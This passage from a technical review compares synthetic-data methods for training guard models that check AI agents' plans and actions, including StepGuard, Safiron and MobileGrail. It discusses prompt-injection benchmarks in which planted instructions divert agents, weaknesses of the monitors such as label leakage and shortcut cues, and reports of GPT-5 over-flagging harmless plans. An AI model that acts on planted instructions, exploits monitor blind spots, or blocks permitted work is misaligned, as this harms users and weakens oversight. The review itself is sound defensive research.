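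The filter had only a small effect. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a guard on 4,000 examples with and without it. The best version raised accuracy from 93.9% to 95.1%, and raised how often the guard identified the right kind of risk from 55.6% to 60.2%. Simple cut-offs on the scores gave no consistent benefit. The best filter learned from about 1,400 keep-or-discard decisions that people made while building the test set, so it may also have made the training data more like the test.

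The proportion of risky plans mattered much more than the amount of data. When Huang and colleagues raised the ratio of risky to harmless plans from 1:3 to 4:1, detection of risky plans rose by 15 to 20 points. Increasing the data from 2,000 to 10,000 examples often added only 2 to 5 points.

The final guard, Safiron, is an 8-billion-parameter model trained first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. The test set, Pre-Exec Bench, has 1,001 harmless and 671 risky plans generated by eight open models, and three reviewers had to approve every pair. The first column below gives published figures, and the second is calculated from the published accuracies.

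| Model | Risky plans flagged | Harmless plans passed |
|---|---|---|
| Safiron, fine-tuning only | 93.9% | 97% |
| Safiron, with reinforcement learning | 97.3% | 93% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.3% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 82.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 99.0% | 5% |

GPT-5 flagged almost every plan as risky, which Huang and colleagues describe as exaggerated caution. But the benchmark counts a plan as risky only if a model injected a risk, and an unedited plan that handles money or private data may also carry some risk. Safiron was trained on data labeled by the same rule and made with the same four kinds of edit, so part of its lead probably comes from having learned the benchmark's definition of a risky plan.

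In a smaller test, two people working in AI security edited harmless AuraGen plans by hand to make them harmful. This gave 50 harmless and 50 harmful plans for each of two multi-agent systems. With a second model converting different log formats into one, Safiron's accuracy was above 90%, somewhat below its result on Pre-Exec Bench. The margin of error is about 6 points with 100 plans per system, and the harmless plans still came from AuraGen.

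The method's main limitation is that each label covers a whole plan. Safiron checks the plan before the agent acts, so it can't respond to what a tool returns partway through. Its yes-or-no label also doesn't identify which step is at fault, information a guard needs if it has to approve actions one at a time.

### Four versions of one decision

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, designed their data around a single step. Their generator, StepGen, works as follows:

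1. The program samples a source of risk, a way for the agent to fail, a kind of harm, and 8 to 15 tools from a pool of about 9,200.
2. A language model, GLM-5.1, drafts a scenario and turns it into a structured plan. For each step, the plan records the tool, whether the step is unsafe, and where each input comes from: the user, an earlier tool result or the system. One step must be the designated unsafe one, or the program asks for a new plan.
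3. GLM-5.1 plays both the agent and its environment and carries out the plan, which produces the unsafe trajectory.
4. The program keeps everything before the unsafe step and has GLM-5.1 write the rest again in two safe ways. In one, the agent refuses to go on. In the other, it notices the risk and completes the task by safer means.
5. GLM-5.1 writes a separate harmless trajectory that uses the same tools for a different request.

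Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space by deleting old drafts of the annual report. The agent lists the folder and finds nine drafts and the signed final version. The four trajectories could be:

| Version | What happened before | What the agent does next | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | The request and the folder listing | Deletes the whole folder, including the signed report | Unsafe |
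| Refusal | The same | Declines to delete anything, because the folder contains the signed report | Safe |
| Safer way | The same | Deletes the nine drafts by name | Safe |
| Harmless use | Another user asks for a folder of test files to be removed | Deletes the whole folder | Safe |

The first three versions share the same history, so a guard can't identify the unsafe one from the request or the listing. A guard trained only on these three would learn that deleting a whole folder is always unsafe, so the fourth version shows a case where it is safe. For 15 especially sensitive tools, such as those for payments, StepGen also pairs each unsafe use with an authorised use of the same tool.

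In StepGen, GLM-5.1 rewrites everything after the decision, so the later steps can fit the new action. This largely avoids AuraGen's problem of leftover steps that no longer make sense, but the trajectories may have little in common after the branch. A refusal usually ends the trajectory at once, so a guard that reads complete trajectories can learn that short ones ending in a refusal are safe. A guard that sees only the history and the next proposed action doesn't get this clue. StepGuard's training set contains equal numbers of complete-trajectory and next-action examples.

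In a batch about instructions planted in material that the agent reads, StepGen produced 5,250 groups, of which 1,630 (31%) passed both checks. First, a program checked formats, tool calls and the origin of each input, and passed 96.2% of the groups. GLM-5.1 then scored each remaining group on six points, including whether the designated step was the unsafe one, and passed 32.3% of those.

The final training set may also contain fewer matched versions than the design suggests. StepGen kept 2,908 unsafe and 7,907 safe trajectories across all batches. Zheng and colleagues sampled 3,500 training examples of each label, so at least 4,400 safe trajectories went unused. They describe balancing labels and types of example but not keeping matched versions together, so many unsafe examples may have lost some or all of their safe counterparts.

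### How well StepGuard protects an agent

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned StepGuard, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 3,000 examples with explanations written by GPT-5.4, then used 4,000 more for reinforcement learning. It judged 84.8% of single actions correctly on average. TS-Guard, an earlier guard for single actions, averaged 84.0%, and StepGuard's base model averaged 79.3% before this training. On complete trajectories, StepGuard averaged 83.0%, the same as GPT-5.4.

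Several guards then checked every tool call of one agent. AgentDojo and AgentDyn test whether planted instructions can divert an agent from its task. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests, and also includes harmless tasks. Lower figures are better for attacks and harmful actions.

| Guard | AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | AgentDojo: tasks done | AgentDyn: attacks that succeed | AgentDyn: tasks done | AgentHarm: harm score | AgentHarm: harmless tasks done |
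|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 89.7 | 21.2 | 73.3 | 22.8 | 70.9 |
| Untrained base model | 12.3 | 93.0 | 15.7 | 70.0 | 14.0 | 67.3 |
| TS-Guard | 6.2 | 92.8 | 13.8 | 70.0 | 5.4 | 58.4 |
| StepGuard | 1.2 | 90.7 | 9.3 | 66.7 | 3.4 | 52.8 |

Averaged over AgentDojo and AgentDyn, StepGuard reduced successful attacks by 77.3% and lowered the task completion rate by 2.8 points. On AgentDojo, successful attacks fell by 95% with no drop in task completion. On AgentDyn, where tasks are longer and outside material sometimes contains instructions the agent should follow, successful attacks fell by 56% and task completion fell by 6.6 points. These averages exclude AgentHarm, where the guarded agent completed about a quarter fewer harmless tasks.

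### What the matched versions did not fix

After fine-tuning alone, StepGuard judged 91.1% of unsafe examples correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones, even though half of its training examples were safe and the generator was designed to prevent false alarms.

The structure of the groups may be part of the reason. In the folder example, the signed report is a warning sign that appears in the history of the unsafe version and two of the safe ones, but not in the third safe version, the harmless use. If half of the training examples are unsafe and the safe half draws equally on the three safe versions, an example with a warning sign is unsafe 60% of the time, and an example without one is never unsafe. The warning sign therefore still predicts the label, even if a guard ignores how the agent responds to it. The two safe versions with the warning sign may also be too easy, because the agent in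 them says it has noticed the risk. They teach a guard little about an agent that acts safely without mentioning the risk.

The finished guard's errors fit this account. Zheng and colleagues reviewed all 575 of its mistakes on the test sets. Of the 307 false alarms, 134 were harmless uses of sensitive tools and 79 were suspicious situations that the agent had handled safely. Together, these made up more than two thirds of the false alarms, and they were the two kinds that the harmless uses and safe branches in the training data were supposed to prevent. The 268 misses were more varied, but many were cases where the guard had to connect several steps or know what a tool does.

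Reinforcement learning reduced the false alarms. In the standard method, GRPO, the model generates several answers to each example and is trained to favor those that score above the group's average. Zheng and colleagues' version, Balance-GRPO, gives more weight to whichever class the guard is currently less accurate on.

| Training | Safe examples judged correctly | Unsafe examples judged correctly |
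|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| Then GRPO | 75.3% | 88.3% |
| Then GRPO with fixed extra weight on safe examples | 85.4% | 77.5% |
| Then Balance-GRPO | 78.4% | 86.4% |

The guard's accuracy rises on safe examples but falls on unsafe ones, which suggests that the training mostly raised its threshold for an alarm. The signal-detection calculation used earlier for Tailor supports this, since it puts the score distributions of safe and unsafe examples almost equally far apart after fine-tuning (1.85 standard deviations) and after Balance-GRPO (1.88). A better threshold still helps in practice. With Balance-GRPO instead of ordinary GRPO, the guarded agent completed 5.4 points more of its tasks on AgentDojo and 6.7 points more on AgentDyn, while the attack rates rose by only 0.3 points.

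No published ablation measures how much the matched branches contribute. One ablation adds labels for mid-trajectory actions, which raised average accuracy on complete trajectories from 80.4% to 83.8%. Another adds harmless uses of the same tools, which raised the F1 score from 69.2 to 75.2 on TS-Bench-Harm, a test about harmful requests. Both compare training sets of equal size, so more data can't explain the gains. The second is good evidence that a guard needs training examples of sensitive tools being used harmlessly, but those examples are the unmatched part of each group. To isolate the effect of matching, researchers would have to replace the safe branches with an equal number of safe trajectories from unrelated tasks and keep everything else the same.

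The guard transferred well between kinds of risk. Trained on only two of the eight sources of risk, it judged 74.9% of trajectories about the other six correctly. It reached 76.8% when trained on the same number of examples covering all eight, and 49.6% without training. Joshi and He found much weaker transfer between types of edit in sentence pairs. Requests that are harmful in themselves were an exception. Only 2.2% of the trajectories that StepGen kept had that source of risk, and adding 1,000 examples from another dataset raised the F1 score on TS-Bench-Harm by 7.8 points.

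### Changing the action or changing the permission

StepGen's branches change what the agent does while keeping the situation the same. An edit could instead change the situation so that the same action becomes acceptable. In the folder example, the user would ask the agent to delete the whole folder, including the signed report. A guard that has learned to treat the loss of a signed report as unsafe would wrongly flag this version, and none of StepGen's four versions directly tests for that mistake.

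*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) uses this kind of pair for agents that operate a phone. It pairs each unsafe trajectory with a permitted version of the same operation, in which either the user has authorised the operation or acceptable content replaces the forbidden content. The guard can't classify a trajectory from the operation alone and has to compare the operation with what the user allowed.

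They also obtain their labels differently. StepGen's environment is mostly a language model that describes what a tool would return. Zhang and colleagues built 32 phone applications that record the effect of every action, such as a money transfer or a changed setting. A trajectory counts as unsafe only if the software records an effect and a verifier decides that it goes beyond what the user authorised. The verifier still has to judge permission, but it doesn't have to guess whether the effect occurred.

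Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier guards for phones used one label both for harmful actions and for the point at which the guard should step in. Because a guard should step in before the harm occurs, researchers marked early steps as unsafe, even innocent ones such as opening an app. The guard then learned to reject harmless tasks that begin the same way. *MobileGrail* uses two labels. "Unsafe" marks only the action that commits the violation. "Block" is optional from the first action that the user's request no longer explains, and required at the violation itself. If the folder example took place on a phone, the guard could block when the agent selected the signed report for deletion, and would have to block when the agent confirmed the deletion. Listing the folder would still be labelled safe.

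The guard learned from 21,605 steps in 2,239 trajectories, first by imitating a larger model and then by reinforcement learning with rewards tied to the recorded effects. On a test of 210 unsafe trajectories, each paired with its permitted version, a trained 2-billion-parameter model intercepted 76.2% of violations, up from 64.5% for the same model with only a prompt. Premature blocking fell from 58.6% to 5.2%. Most of the test used applications absent from the training data. On a separate benchmark of 110 tasks, the guard reduced fully successful attacks from 13 to 3 and raised completed tasks from 48 to 58. StepGuard's training, in contrast, mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. The comparison with a prompted model doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the permitted versions, since the training also introduced the second label and a running record of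 what the user had authorised.

Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *EMBGUARD*, change both the action and the situation. Their guard looks at an image and judges whether a robot's next action is physically dangerous. One of their examples is a plant on a windowsill with a power strip directly below it. Watering the plant is dangerous, but moving the power strip is not. Each scenario has up to four kinds of variant:

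- The hazard is present and the action triggers it.
- Several hazards are present, and different actions trigger different ones.
- The hazard is present, but the action avoids it.
- The action is the same, but the hazard is gone.

The last two are the two kinds of matched safe example. A guard trained on both can't rely on the power strip alone or on watering alone, because the label depends on the combination.

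Choi and colleagues describe each hazard as a scene graph, with entries such as "power strip, beneath, plant pot", and edit the graph instead of the scenario's text. They found that changing the text can accidentally alter the dangerous arrangement and is hard to check. GPT-5.1 extracts the graphs and writes a description of each edited one, and an image model draws the scene. A round-trip check then turns each relation of the hazard into a question about the image and discards the image if any answer is wrong. From 17,000 variants, the pipeline produced 15,100 pairs of an image and an action.

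The check takes its questions from the relations that make up the hazard, so when an edit removes the hazard, it also removes those questions. If the image model draws a power strip under the window anyway, the check misses it and the image gets the label "safe". Variants that change only the action don't have this problem, because both versions can use the same image. The dataset contains 8,700 images for its 15,100 pairs, so many images appear with more than one action.

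Choi and colleagues assembled a test set of 329 real-world images without reusing training scenes. Open models without this training did poorly on it. The 4-billion-parameter model they started from judged 47.3% of the images correctly, and a 235-billion-parameter model judged 49.5% correctly. They report that their trained guards, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, perform about as well as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and raise far fewer false alarms.

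*AgentDoG* (Dongrui Liu, Qihan Ren and colleagues, 2026) generates agent trajectories from structured plans. Each plan specifies the tools, the steps, the point where the risk appears and whether the agent will deal with it. Language models then act out the plan. The pipeline chooses a safe or unsafe outcome before it writes each task, so the safe and unsafe trajectories come from different tasks and are not matched pairs. Each trajectory has one label for the whole. About 52% of more than 100,000 trajectories passed the pipeline's checks.

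This training improved judgements of complete trajectories. A 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 68.4% to 91.8% on R-Judge, a benchmark by other researchers, and from 61.6% to 92.8% on ATBench, which the same pipeline generated with a separate set of tools. But in Zheng and colleagues' tests, the guard judged only 52.5% of single actions correctly, compared with 79.3% for an untrained model of the same size. In a related comparison, it recognised 98.8% of unsafe cases but only 26.5% of safe ones. This may be because a guard that learns only whether a long trajectory contains something unsafe does not learn to identify the unsafe action. However, *AgentDoG* and *StepGuard* differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to their data.

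### What simulated trajectories give away

Simulated agents tend to explain their decisions. StepGen prompts GLM-5.1 to write a safer branch in which the agent recognises the risk and briefly explains it. A guard that reads the agent's reasoning can get the answer from that explanation. Real agents may avoid a risk without comment, or mention it and go ahead anyway.

*AgentDoG* has a more serious version of this problem. After the last step, a model writes a summary of how the attack succeeded or how the agent stopped it, and the pipeline adds this summary to the trajectory. If the guard receives the summary during training, the text it has to judge contains the label. The high score on ATBench would then mean less, because the benchmark's trajectories come from the same procedure.

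In StepGen, the model that writes each of an unsafe agent's actions can see the full plan, including the mistake it has to make. A real agent goes wrong because it has misread something or trusted the wrong source, and its earlier steps may already show signs of confusion. Those signs may be missing from StepGen's scripted examples. In AuraGen, a model writes the harmless plan and then edits it to make the risky one, so only the risky plans have gone through a second round of writing. A safety model trained on these plans could learn to recognize the generator's style in the edited text instead of the risk.

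In StepGen, GLM-5.1 plans the scenario, plays the agent and the environment, labels each action and audits the result, so an error about what a user's request permits can pass through every stage. GPT-5.4 then writes the explanations for fine-tuning, and Zheng and colleagues discard those that contradict the labels. This catches a labelling error only if GPT-5.4's explanation contradicts the label it was given. They acknowledge that the data may inherit the generating model's errors, and they did not have people audit the training labels.

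AuraGen divides the work among more sources. Mixtral writes the plans, scores from DeepSeek-R1 train the scoring model, and human decisions train the filter. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) uses the widest range, with 74 open models that each write pairs of a risky example and a harmless one with similar wording. Since the same model writes both examples in a pair, its style reveals little about which one is risky, and the variety of models keeps any one model's quirks from dominating the data. Variety doesn't guarantee correct labels, though, because different models can make the same mistakes, as Paranjape and colleagues' reading models did.

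The best check is to test a guard on the behaviour of agents that weren't acting out a plan. Zheng and colleagues did this on a small scale with 100 traces from a public NVIDIA dataset. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), which they cite as the source of the data, describes a working research assistant that searches documents and the web. The assistant's developers inserted attacks into the text that the search tools returned, but they didn't script how the assistant reacted.

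Zheng and colleagues read every trace and labelled it by what the agent did. Half of the traces were unsafe, and 25 of the 50 safe ones contained an attack that the agent did not act on. The counts below follow from the published accuracies and F1 scores.

| Guard | Unsafe traces flagged (of 50) | Safe traces flagged (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 17 | 11 |
| AgentDoG | 34 | 27 |
| StepGuard, fine-tuning only | 42 | 25 |
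| StepGuard, then GRPO | 41 | 16 |
| StepGuard, then Balance-GRPO | 44 | 12 |

AgentDoG could hardly tell safe traces from unsafe ones. After fine-tuning, StepGuard recognised most of the unsafe traces but also flagged half of the safe ones, a higher false-alarm rate than on the benchmarks. Reinforcement learning then halved the false alarms and helped the guard find two more unsafe traces, a larger improvement than the benchmark results suggested. The rates are uncertain because there were only 50 traces of each kind, all from one dataset. The finished guard's 12 false alarms are compatible with a true rate of about 14% to 37%.
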